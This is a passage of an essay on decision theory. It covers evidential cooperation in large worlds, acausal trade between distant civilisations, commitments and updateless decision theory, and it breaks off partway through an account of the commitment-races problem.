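Suppose Row and Column each have 10 units of some resource. A unit is worth 1 to its owner, or 3 to the other agent if the owner spends it on the other's goals. Each gets 10 if both keep their units and 30 if both give them away. If only one gives its units away, it gets nothing and the other gets 40. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a larger gain from cooperation than in the table used so far, where giving up 1 brings the other player only 2.

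Now suppose Column gives only if it reasons as Row does and Row gives. Let r be the probability Row assigns to Column reasoning as Row does. If Row gives, its expected payoff is 30r. If Row keeps its units, so does Column, and Row gets 10. For an evidential decision theorist, giving is better if 30r > 10, or r > 1/3.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, derives the general condition. If an agent can either secure an amount b for itself or provide an amount B to a similar agent, providing is better when

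B > b / (P(C | C) − P(C | D)),

where the probabilities are again those of the other agent cooperating, given that the first cooperates or defects. With B = 3 and b = 1, the difference must be above 1/3. With the usual payoffs, B is 2 and the difference must be above 1/2. A more valuable exchange therefore needs less similarity.

But r depends on more than similarity. Column must exist, work out that Row exists and what Row wants, and reason as Row does. If Row gives each of these three conditions a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, r is about 34%, which is barely enough. At 60% each, r is about 22%, and Row should keep its units.

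### Many partners with weak links

For any single distant civilisation, r is probably far lower than that, but Oesterheld argues that the number of civilisations can make up for it. He uses "multiverse" for any universe, or collection of universes, large enough to contain very many agents. This kind of cooperation is also called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

His version of Hofstadter's poll shows how having more players strengthens the case for cooperating. Each of 20 players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. If one player's cooperation raises each other player's probability of cooperating by d, it brings that player an extra 38d dollars on average. This is more than the $5 from defecting when d is above about 13 percentage points. With 1,000 other players, d only has to be above 0.25 percentage points.

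Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of the agents in the multiverse make decisions that are uncorrelated with those of the agent who is deciding. If a billion correlated agents remain, and the agent's choice to cooperate is evidence that raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, the agent can expect 10 million more cooperators. As long as the billion decisions are mostly independent of each other, a large number of extra cooperators is close to certain, so he denies that this is a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. How much good they do is less certain because, as *ECL potential objections and FAQ* points out, agents who reason alike tend to share biases and may make the same mistakes.

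Large numbers of agents multiply the losses as well as the gains, because agents with the same values as the giver also give up resources. Suppose that a million agents share Row's values, a million share Column's, and all of them care equally about what happens everywhere. If Row's giving makes each of the others 1% more likely to give, Row can expect 10,000 more gifts from Column's side, a gain of 300,000 by Row's values, and 10,000 more from its own side, a loss of 100,000. Row's own loss of 10 hardly matters. But if Row's giving made agents on its own side 4% more likely to give, and those on Column's side still only 1%, the loss would be 400,000 and giving would be a mistake. In a very large universe, the decision depends less on how strong the links are than on how far they extend to agents with different values.

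Oesterheld argues that an agent's trading partners need not be close copies of it, which would want the same things and so have little to trade. A decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, not which goals to have, so agents with very different values could use the same theory. He mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who agree that non-causal considerations matter but have quite different values. Two people are weak evidence about the rest of the universe, but the general point does not depend on them.

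The links could also be negative, so that cooperating would make others less likely to cooperate. Oesterheld finds this implausible, since most people would raise their estimate of how many others cooperate if they learned that one distant agent does. Negative links are also limited mathematically, because the members of a large group can't all be opposites of each other, even though two agents can. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but never below −1/(4(n − 1)).

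Distance even helps cooperation here, because it keeps agents from learning how the others will choose. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting such polls tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then adds almost nothing to what the player knows about the others, so the evidential case for cooperating disappears. People on Earth often have such information about each other, which is one reason Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little among them, but nobody will ever have it about a civilisation beyond the horizon.

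### Helping agents that cannot help back

In a repeated game, a player has reason to help only someone whose response can eventually benefit that player. Oesterheld drops this requirement by imagining a long line of players who reason alike, each of whom can either give $5 to the next player or take $2. Nobody can repay the player behind them. But a player who doesn't know their place in the line probably has someone behind them reasoning the same way, so giving is evidence that they will receive $5, while taking gets them only $2. An advanced civilisation could have the same reason to help a primitive one that can offer it nothing.

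Helping agents who don't reason this way at all brings no such benefit, so Oesterheld would exclude them. He warns against excluding any others, because an agent that looks for convenient exclusions should expect others to find some that exclude it. Pretending to cooperate is also pointless here, since it is evidence that distant agents are pretending too. It can work in ordinary life, where others respond to what they see.

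### A compromise among values

When many participants want different things, each has to decide whose goals to serve and how much. Oesterheld argues that they should all maximise the same compromise, a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. This form comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that a compromise must be a weighted sum if it ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every participant does.

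Participants who give their own values extra weight will sometimes pass up a chance to give another participant slightly more than they would lose themselves. Everyone would be better off if everyone took such chances. Treutlein proves more generally that unless all participants maximise the same weighted sum, some other outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none.

Choosing the weights is harder, as Oesterheld shows with three players who own cakes and can send each other pieces but can't talk.

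| Player | Worth of a strawberry cake | Worth of a vanilla cake | Owns at first | Might own after trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (1) | 2 vanilla (2) |

All three gain from this trade. But if they maximised the sum of their payoffs, player 2 would get all the strawberry cake, player 1 would get all the vanilla, and player 3 would get nothing, which is worse for player 3 than keeping the one cake. Weighting the payoffs differently changes who loses, but no choice of weights reliably benefits all three.

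Oesterheld wants weights that give every participant the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure it. Treutlein would rather choose the outcome directly. He favours the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the participants' gains over what they would get without a compromise. Distant agents don't actually bargain, but a solution with simple and plausible axioms might stand out enough for them to settle on it separately. (Threats and disputes over division make this harder.)

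### Treutlein's model

Treutlein turns these ideas into a game with n agents, each of which has a type that covers its values and its circumstances. An agent knows its own type and has beliefs about everyone else's. The expected utility of an agent of type t is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u(t′, t),

where the sum runs over all types t′. Here u(t′, t) is what an agent of type t′ contributes to the goals of type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any given other agent being of type t′. The formula assumes that contributions simply add up, which excludes agents who care about, say, average happiness across the universe.

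When n is large, the first term hardly matters. An agent of type t benefits from a compromise if it expects to gain more from other types than it expects to lose from other agents of its own type, as in the example with a million agents on each side. An agent that is certain everyone shares its type has nobody to trade with.

The model also covers uncertainty about which agents are similar. Treutlein divides each type into agents whose choices are linked and agents whose choices are independent. The independent agents act the same way whatever the linked ones decide, so they don't affect the comparison. Even a small share of linked agents is enough for trade if n is large. But an agent should expect to gain less from trade if it is more confident in its link to agents with its own values than in its link to others, just as it would if agents with other values were rarer.

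Spohn's dependency equilibrium is a concept for players whose choices may depend on each other. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if each type does at least as well as it would by pursuing only its own goals. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium if the alternative is that everyone pursues their own goals. Treutlein leaves open how an agent could justify the belief behind such an equilibrium, "if I choose this compromise, so will they".

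Some agents may also prefer to cooperate in a smaller group. In one example, three agents get 3 each without cooperation. The Nash bargaining solution gives them about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. In another example, two agents can raise their payoffs from 5 to 8 by pursuing a shared goal, which reduces a third agent's payoff from 15 to at most 5. No compromise can both give the third agent its original 15 and keep the other two from leaving.

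### How uncertainty shrinks trade

In the example with 10 units, every unit given is worth the same, so Row gives either everything or nothing. More often, the first help takes few resources and further help takes more. Trade can then suffer the "double decrease" that Stuart Armstrong describes in his series *Acausal trade* (2017).

Suppose that raising the other agent's payoff by x lowers an agent's own payoff by x²/2. If both agents are sure that the other exists and will trade, each raises the other's payoff by 1 and loses 1/2, for a net gain of 1/2. Now suppose that each gives the other only a probability q of existing. Raising the other's payoff is then worthwhile only up to q, which lowers the agent's own payoff by q²/2. In return, each receives q with probability q, or q² on average, so the net gain is q²/2. Halving the probability cuts the gain to a quarter, because the partner is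 less likely to exist and, if it does, has the same doubts and so gives less.

Treutlein finds the same effect when the value of a goal grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If it grows with the logarithm instead, trade remains much more beneficial. His formulas give the following gains for two equally common types, compared with each type pursuing only its own goals. The last column assumes a billion units of resources.

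| Probability that another agent has the other values | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

An agent with vast resources and logarithmic returns can do a lot for others while losing little itself. Whether trade between distant civilisations would be worthwhile therefore depends on how quickly their returns diminish, which nobody knows.

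### Guessing what distant agents want

An agent also has to know which goals to serve. Armstrong argues that some values are much easier to trade with than others. Simple values are easier to guess, and popular ones have more agents ready to reciprocate. Values that don't compete are ideal, since if one agent likes staples and another likes green things, both can make green staples. An agent that wants as much as possible of something is easy to help from anywhere, but one that wants a high average is almost impossible to help, because an extra copy may lower the average.

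Other agents must also be able to guess easily that a trader exists. If the agents Row most wants to trade with think agents like Row are rare, they will do little for it, and Row can't tell them that it exists.

Oesterheld thinks that studying biological and cultural evolution can provide at least weak evidence about the values of distant agents. In the meantime, he suggests cautious rules that require little knowledge of those values, such as not seriously harming widespread values for a small gain. He also suggests that people make sure their descendants, who should understand the question better, cooperate in this way. These rules capture only part of the gain that a detailed bargain would.

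### Norms instead of detailed bargains

Modelling a partner could be very expensive. In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, rejects this picture. Just as FairBot reaches cooperation by proof, he argues, civilisations could write out arguments about each other far more cheaply than they could run nested simulations. One of his tools is Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. With □ again meaning "Peano arithmetic proves", it says that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x:

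1. If x is true, then so is □x → x. PA can verify this, so □x implies □(□x → x).
2. By the assumption, □(□x → x) implies x. Together with step 1, this proves □x → x.
3. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x). By the assumption, x follows.

Critch takes x to be support for a norm. If civilisations would support the norm after verifying that such support holds up under reflection, they can conclude that they do support it, without an endless chain. But the lemma works for any x that meets its condition, so it doesn't determine which norm they should adopt. A commenter defended simulation, suggesting that civilisations could replace the inner simulations with stand-ins or combine simulation with reasoning.

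Critch's main proposal is that a civilisation should work out what a great many civilisations value and provide it, since all of them might then reward it. He thinks this would work better than looking for individual partners. Civilisations could also support general norms together, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade. He compares this to moral philosophy, and his leading candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing into another's body, home or territory without consent. On this view, aliens should get humanity's consent before they visit Earth. He doesn't think such norms are compelling enough that everyone would follow them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not do so automatically.

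Broad norms require much less knowledge of any one partner, but Critch defers most of his argument for boundaries specifically. Human morality may reflect human circumstances, and distant civilisations might share norms that humans wouldn't guess. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their utility functions instead, much as Oesterheld proposes. He added that many participants might be AI systems that other civilisations had created by accident, whose values are even harder to predict. Critch replied that merging already requires norms, because the parties must agree on how to combine their utility functions and what to do about a party that has exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share.

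A third commenter asked why powerful aliens would treat humanity well when it has so little to offer. Oesterheld's line of players suggests an answer: the powerful may help the weak in the hope that someone still more powerful will help them in turn. But this applies only if humans' reasoning is linked to the aliens' choices.

### The causal objection

Row could also plan to give and then keep its 10 units at the last moment. Fox answers that a good enough predictor would foresee this and keep its own units too. A causal decision theorist would still keep the units, as in the one-shot dilemma, even with better estimates of distant values or stronger links.

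A causal decision theorist can gain by committing itself before anyone predicts or copies it, but Oesterheld points out that this doesn't extend to civilisations elsewhere, because nothing the agent will become can causally affect their decisions.

Treutlein mentions a possible wager for people who are unsure which decision theory is right. In the example with a million agents on each side, Row loses 10 by giving if CDT is correct and gains nearly 200,000 if EDT is. If Row can compare the two amounts on one scale, it should give as long as it assigns EDT a probability above 1 in 20,000. Someone who is certain of CDT has no reason to accept the wager, and others may object to following a theory because its stakes are larger.

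## How the decision theories treat commitments

A causal decision theorist would keep its 10 units in an acausal trade, but it may still wish it could make promises it was sure to honor. A commitment binds an agent's later actions, either through outside means, such as a contract, or through the way the agent makes decisions. The theories disagree about which commitments are worth making and whether an agent that never made one should sometimes act as if it had.

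### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker gets a ride out of the desert only if the driver expects him to pay on arrival, when she can no longer make him. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payment at $1,000, the value of the rescue at $1,000,000 and the accuracy of her judgement at 99%. If death counts as 0, his prospects are:

Reliable payer: 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010

Non-payer: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

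With these stakes, it is better to be a payer if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%.

| | Before the ride | In town | Expected payoff without a binding promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Would bind himself to pay if he could | Refuses | 10,000 |
| EDT | Would bind himself to pay if he could | Refuses | 10,000 |
| FDT | Expects to pay and needs no binding | Pays | 989,010 |
| Updateless agent | Has "pay if rescued" as his policy | Pays | 989,010 |

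A CDT hitchhiker at the cash machine refuses to pay, because the rescue has already happened and paying would cost him $1,000 without bringing about anything he wants. An EDT hitchhiker also refuses. He would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because his choice there is evidence about the contents, but at the cash machine he already knows that the driver rescued him, so paying would be evidence only that he will be $1,000 poorer. Both hitchhikers can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that he will pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

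An FDT hitchhiker asks what would follow if his decision function returned "refuse" in this situation. The driver's judgement depends on that function, so she would probably have left him behind. He therefore compares an expected value of 989,010 for paying with 10,000 for refusing, and he pays even though he can see that he is already in town. An updateless agent also pays, because he follows the policy that looked best before he knew whether she would take him.

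Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the chooser, on seeing the money, would leave the $1,000 behind. Most people think someone who sees two full boxes should take both, yet many think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, since the hitchhiker would be cheating a person who saved his life. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the second box's contents. They find this alarming in a theory of rational choice, because an agent can always ignore information it has no use for.

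### Buying a commitment in advance

Before the driver assesses him, the CDT hitchhiker has good reason to bind himself. Suppose he can sign a contract to forfeit $2,000 if he fails to pay her. At the cash machine, refusing would cost him $2,000 and paying only $1,000, so he would pay. He knows this in the desert, so he can promise honestly, and the driver can see that. The contract raises his expected payoff from 10,000 to 989,010, so it is worth up to 979,010 to him. The gain is entirely causal, because signing changes what the driver finds when she assesses him.

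A CDT agent won't accept a commitment merely because it is correlated with good outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering the agent a binding commitment to take one box in Newcomb's problem, starting before the predictor examines the agent. It would eagerly accept, because the commitment makes a full box far more likely. They also imagine offering it a binding commitment not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, starting before the cancer spreads. It would decline, because this commitment would not affect its health.

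An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure could make all the useful commitments at once, and CDT recommends doing so. Suppose one predictor scans the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and a second predictor scans it on Wednesday. On Friday, it faces a Newcomb problem from each predictor. The rewrite could not affect Monday's prediction, so the agent designs its successor to take both of the first predictor's boxes. Wednesday's prediction does depend on the new design, so the successor takes only one of the second predictor's boxes. It treats the predictors differently only because of when they did their scans, even if they are equally accurate and use the same method.

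Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, since they expect a correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use. As far as they know, an FDT agent would never want to replace its procedure in a "fair" problem, one whose outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. The oddity may hardly matter for people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) points out that nobody has modelled a human closely enough for it to matter whether the prediction came before or after a change of procedure.

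### Commitments that cannot reach the other party

Timing matters to the successor because it determines which predictions the change can influence. The change can never influence predictions made by an agent beyond the horizon, however late they are made. Suppose Row follows CDT and could bind itself to cooperate with a distant twin. The probability q that Column cooperates would stay the same, so Row's expected payoff would fall from 2q + 1 to 2q. Row would therefore turn down the commitment even if it had no other downside. If Column were nearby and cooperated only when it could see that the other player had made such a commitment, the same commitment would raise Row's payoff from 1 to 2.

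A CDT agent can secure cooperation between places that will later lose contact, if it acts before they do. Suppose a civilisation expects to split into two groups, which will lose contact and then play the dilemma. Before the split, a single decision can bind both groups. If it binds them to cooperate, each gets 2. If it leaves them free, each defects and gets 1. CDT therefore recommends binding them. Civilisations that never shared a past could not have made such a decision.

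An FDT agent doesn't need an opportunity to commit, or anyone to show a commitment to, because its decision function doesn't begin at a particular time. If the distant twin computes the same function, the agent treats "cooperate" as already in force on both sides, just as the hitchhiker treats paying as what he was always going to do. The agent still has to be right that the twin's choice depends on the same function, and no commitment could establish that.

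### Updateless decision theory and counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai proposed the best-known updateless theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and it later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). He imagines an AI that knows its own source code, S, and has received an input X, which contains all its memories and observations. It chooses an output in three steps:

1. It treats the world as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If it is unsure which program the world is, it considers several and gives each a weight.
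2. For each possible output, it estimates how those programs would run if S returned that output on input X. This includes any part of the world whose behaviour logically depends on S, such as an accurate prediction.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility across all the programs.

The agent never changes the weights in response to X. It can leave out programs in which its answer to X makes no difference, but it doesn't leave one out merely because it has observed a different outcome. The second step requires judging what follows from a mathematical supposition. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" but doesn't specify how it would work, so UDT has the same problem with logical counterfactuals as FDT.

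Updateless agents still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white, and scores points for accurate probabilities. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn, just as ordinary updating would. Updateless reasoning and ordinary updating can give different answers when an agent's response to one observation affects what would have happened if it had observed something else.

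Vladimir Nesov had published the standard example five months before Dai's proposal, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 after tails. If it lands tails, Omega explains all this and asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

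0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

while the policy of refusing was worth nothing. A UDT agent therefore pays. CDT and EDT agents would have agreed to the deal beforehand, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, but they refuse when Omega asks.

Nesov rules out the easier reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the deal after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 if it refused. It will never meet Omega again. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin was bound to land tails, so that no version of the agent anywhere collects the $10,000. Unlike the hitchhiker, whose policy of paying saves his life, this agent loses $100 and never gets anything for it.

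In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays makes $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the agent after heads and the same agent after tails. Each can give up $100 so that the other gains $10,000, but they can't causally affect each other because only one of them will ever exist.

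A reader of Nesov's post objected that there might just as well be a "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only when

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p, which means p < 0.33.

Defenders replied that an agent facing Omega has good reason to believe in Omega and none to believe in No-mega. But this reply relies on the agent's present evidence, whereas an updateless agent uses the probabilities it started with. Another reader asked why anyone should trust those initial probabilities over better-informed ones. The same difficulty arises in acausal trade, where an agent must decide which distant partners to take seriously and how they would respond, without ever being able to check.

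Dai's original algorithm chooses a response only to the input that the agent has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that chooses a whole policy f, a mapping from every possible input to an output, by maximising

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

The sum runs over possible world histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the value of E. The agent then takes the action that the best f prescribes for its actual input. The change helps copies that need to act differently. Suppose one copy wakes in a red room and another in a blue room. They win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own input has no reason to prefer either button. The policy "left if red, right if blue" wins every time, but other policies do equally well, so the copies must settle on the same one.

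### Philosophical accounts of resolve

Philosophers had argued about keeping disadvantageous promises long before UDT. In the 1980s, David Gauthier contrasted two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers always choose the act that benefits them most. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even when they could gain by cheating them. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not perfectly.

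How well constrained maximisers do depends on how accurate those judgements are. Suppose half the population is constrained. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other in 90% of their meetings and otherwise both defect, while a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one 20% of the time. With the payoffs used here, constrained maximisers then expect 1.35 per meeting and straightforward ones 1.2. If straightforward maximisers could fool constrained ones more than 30% of the time, the straightforward ones would do better.

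Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. A causal decision theorist can accept his calculation that constrained maximisers do better, but deny that acting on the disposition is therefore rational. The calculation also depends on other people being able to see an agent's disposition. A civilisation beyond the horizon cannot see it, so becoming a constrained maximiser would bring the agent no benefit from that civilisation.

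Gauthier later adopted a narrower test: people should carry out a plan only if they can still expect to do better by finishing it than if they had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes, since he is alive and only $1,000 poorer. The plan to pay Omega $100 fails, because after tails the agent would be better off if it had never been disposed to pay. The test supports keeping promises that have already benefited the agent, but it supports far fewer commitments than UDT does.

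Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" is based on plans. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want later and adopts only plans he will then want to carry out, so in the desert he gives up on the ride. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out, so he pays the driver. In Nesov's case, however, the resolute chooser never had the chance to make a plan, so he would have to act on one he would have made, which is what UDT requires.

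Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, shows how hard it can be to become resolute at will. A billionaire offers $1,000,000 to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. The rules forbid contracts and other outside incentives. The money arrives in the morning, whether or not the person later drinks, so by the afternoon nobody has any reason to drink. Kavka concluded that people who know this at midnight can't form the intention, however much they want the money. A CDT agent would take a pill that made it drink, but it can't get the same result by deciding to. An FDT agent would drink if the billionaire's test works by modelling what it will do in the afternoon. It has no reason to drink if the test detects only a passing state of mind that has no bearing on what it does in the afternoon.

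Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne respond differently in *Bayesianism, infinite decisions, and binding* (2004). They conclude that the agent's decision theory is sound and that the fault lies in her inability to bind herself. In one of their cases, as Meacham retells it in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Whatever else she does, taking one more piece makes no difference to whether she is expelled, so she takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999.

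According to what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle. He also notes that "binding" could mean either having extra options, each of which takes the agent straight to the outcome of some plan, or having the willpower to carry out any plan. Only the extra options help someone who follows standard decision theory, because a person who used willpower to carry out a plan that the theory forbids would no longer be following the theory.

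Even if the Binding Principle is right, it can't justify CDT's result in the twin dilemma. Two distant CDT agents get 1 each even when both are free to bind themselves, since neither would choose to. The causal decision theorist has to say instead that nothing is wrong with this result.

Meacham also describes a "cohesive" decision theory, under which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do. It closely resembles UDT but doesn't treat decisions as the outputs of an algorithm. It has causal and evidential versions. An agent following the causal version would pay the driver but still defect against its distant twin, because it would never have bound itself to cooperate with the twin.

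### The bomb

The sharpest objection to acting on commitments one never made is the bomb case in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the person's choice and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that they would take Right. Its note tells them that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the person's decision function returned "Left", there would almost certainly be no bomb.

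MacAskill argues that any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. FDT violates this principle when it advises a person who can see the bomb and knows what it will do to set it off to save $100. Schwarz traces this kind of advice to the view that whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how well it works out for the agent. He thinks that view is mistaken, because in some situations irrational people do better.

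Demski replies that taking Left is a good bet. Before the prediction, the policy of taking Right is almost certain to cost $100, while the policy of taking Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of causing death. Left is the better policy unless avoiding death is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares someone who complains on seeing the bomb to a gambler who loses at those odds and then decides the bet was unreasonable. He also thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, so that one can judge them by how they do overall, and people who take Left almost never see a bomb.

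Yudkowsky and Soares accept a similar loss in a blackmail case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a program that will otherwise do the victim $1,000,000 of damage, and starts the program only after predicting that the victim will pay. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the demand, provided the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from fewer than one in 1,000 of those who would refuse. If the error rate is 0.09%, agents who would refuse lose $900 on average, while those who would pay lose $1,000.

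These replies show that taking Left is part of a good policy. MacAskill can grant this, because he is asking what someone should do when they already know that the bet has gone badly. A commenter on his critique notes that the answer may depend on what the simulated person saw. If they saw an empty box, the real person's response to a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so UDT also recommends Right. If they saw a bomb, the person now looking at one can't tell whether they are the simulation. Someone who cares only about what happens to themselves would still take Right, since a simulation loses nothing by it and the real person survives. UDT can't express this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would have bound themselves to Left before looking,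 and the first answered that the person in this case had not done so.

MacAskill's alternative, which he calls global CDT, applies CDT separately to everything, including acts, dispositions, rules and characters. On this view, defecting is the right act in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Such a person acts irrationally because of a rational disposition. MacAskill says the disposition is rational if the person will play repeatedly, if past cooperation brings new opportunities, or if others can tell what the person is like. None of these conditions holds between civilisations beyond each other's horizon, so global CDT gives them no reason even to be disposed to cooperate with each other.

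*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to keep FDT's advice without calling it rational. It proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Decision theory would still determine which choices are rational, while a separate "commitment theory" would cover when to commit to acting otherwise. Someone who had made the general commitment would take Left out of loyalty to their past self, while agreeing that the choice made no sense. The post also notes that global CDT gives no reason to pay Omega when the coin was bound to land tails and the agent had never prepared for such a case. It leaves open how to judge what a commitment would have achieved. If one judges by causal effects, the general commitment covers the driver but still not the distant twin.

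### When distant cooperation depends on updateless choice

Objections to taking the box with the bomb don't apply to every form of cooperation without contact. MacDermott and colleagues show that in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an updateless form of CDT takes one box, because the agent's decision rule physically influences the prediction. This result depends on the agent ignoring what it has seen, not on logical causality. The other cases can be classified by which of the two they depend on, assuming that each predictor examined the agent itself.

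| | Pays the driver | Pays Omega after tails | Takes the box with the bomb | Cooperates with a distant twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No | No | No |
| EDT | No | No | No | Yes |
| Updateless CDT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updateless EDT and FDT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An EDT agent avoids the bomb and cooperates with its twin, while an updateless CDT agent takes the bomb and defects. Someone who finds the bomb case decisive against updatelessness can therefore still cooperate in the one-shot dilemma, because neither player there observes anything that an updateless agent could ignore.

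The same issue arises when distant agents learn what position they are in. Suppose that Oesterheld's line, in which each player either gives $5 to the next or takes $2, has 1,000 players, and one learns that it is first, with nobody behind it to give it anything. An EDT agent takes the $2, since its choice is no longer evidence about what it will receive. An updateless agent gives, because before anyone knew their place, a policy of giving even from first place meant a 1 in 1,000 chance of being first and forgoing $2, and an equal chance of being second and gaining $5. A civilisation that discovered it was the most powerful in existence would be in the first player's position. An evidential reasoner would then have no reason to help weaker civilisations unless it had bound itself before finding out.

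## The race to commit first

The hitchhiker's commitment to pay benefits both him and the driver. Agents can also use commitments to gain at each other's expense, and then each has a reason to commit first.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
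|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Row goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Neither move dominates, because each driver's best move is the opposite of the other's. The game has two Nash equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10 and has an expected payoff of −0.1.

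Suppose Row throws its steering wheel out of the window while Column watches. Column now has to choose between −1 and −10, so it swerves and Row gets 1. Causal decision theory recommends throwing the wheel away, because this causes Column to swerve.

If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. If two drivers who keep their wheels will both swerve, throwing the wheel out gives a driver a payoff of 1 when the other keeps theirs and −10 when the other throws theirs out. Keeping it gives 0 and −1 in the same two cases. These are the payoffs of Chicken, so the drivers have moved the same problem to an earlier moment. Each does better to throw the wheel out if the chance that the other will do so is below 1/10. If both drivers think the chance is that low, both will throw out their wheels and crash.

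### Gaining an advantage by thinking less

If Column can predict Row's choice, it doesn't need to see the wheel fly out. Row then wins if it is the kind of driver who goes straight whatever it learns about Column. Column's choice comes later in logical time because it depends on Row's. Column gets −1 even though it knows more than Row does.

To stay earlier, Row has to fix its choice without first working out Column's. If it worked out that Column was going straight, its best reply would be to swerve. Row therefore has a reason to stop thinking about Column, and a choice that takes little thought is also easier for Column to predict. But a driver who decides this quickly may overlook something important, such as the possibility that the other driver has stopped thinking for the same reason.

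### The commitment races problem

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this danger extends well beyond Chicken. His argument concerns "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. It has five steps:

1. A consequentialist will threaten others if it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
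2. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one made in bad faith, unless doing so would damage its reputation too much.
3. An agent that commits first can therefore control much of what later agents do. Reputation often prevents this in everyday life, but it may not when the stakes are high. Repeated play doesn't rule it out either, since repeated games have so many equilibria.
4. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, although all of them would benefit from learning more first.
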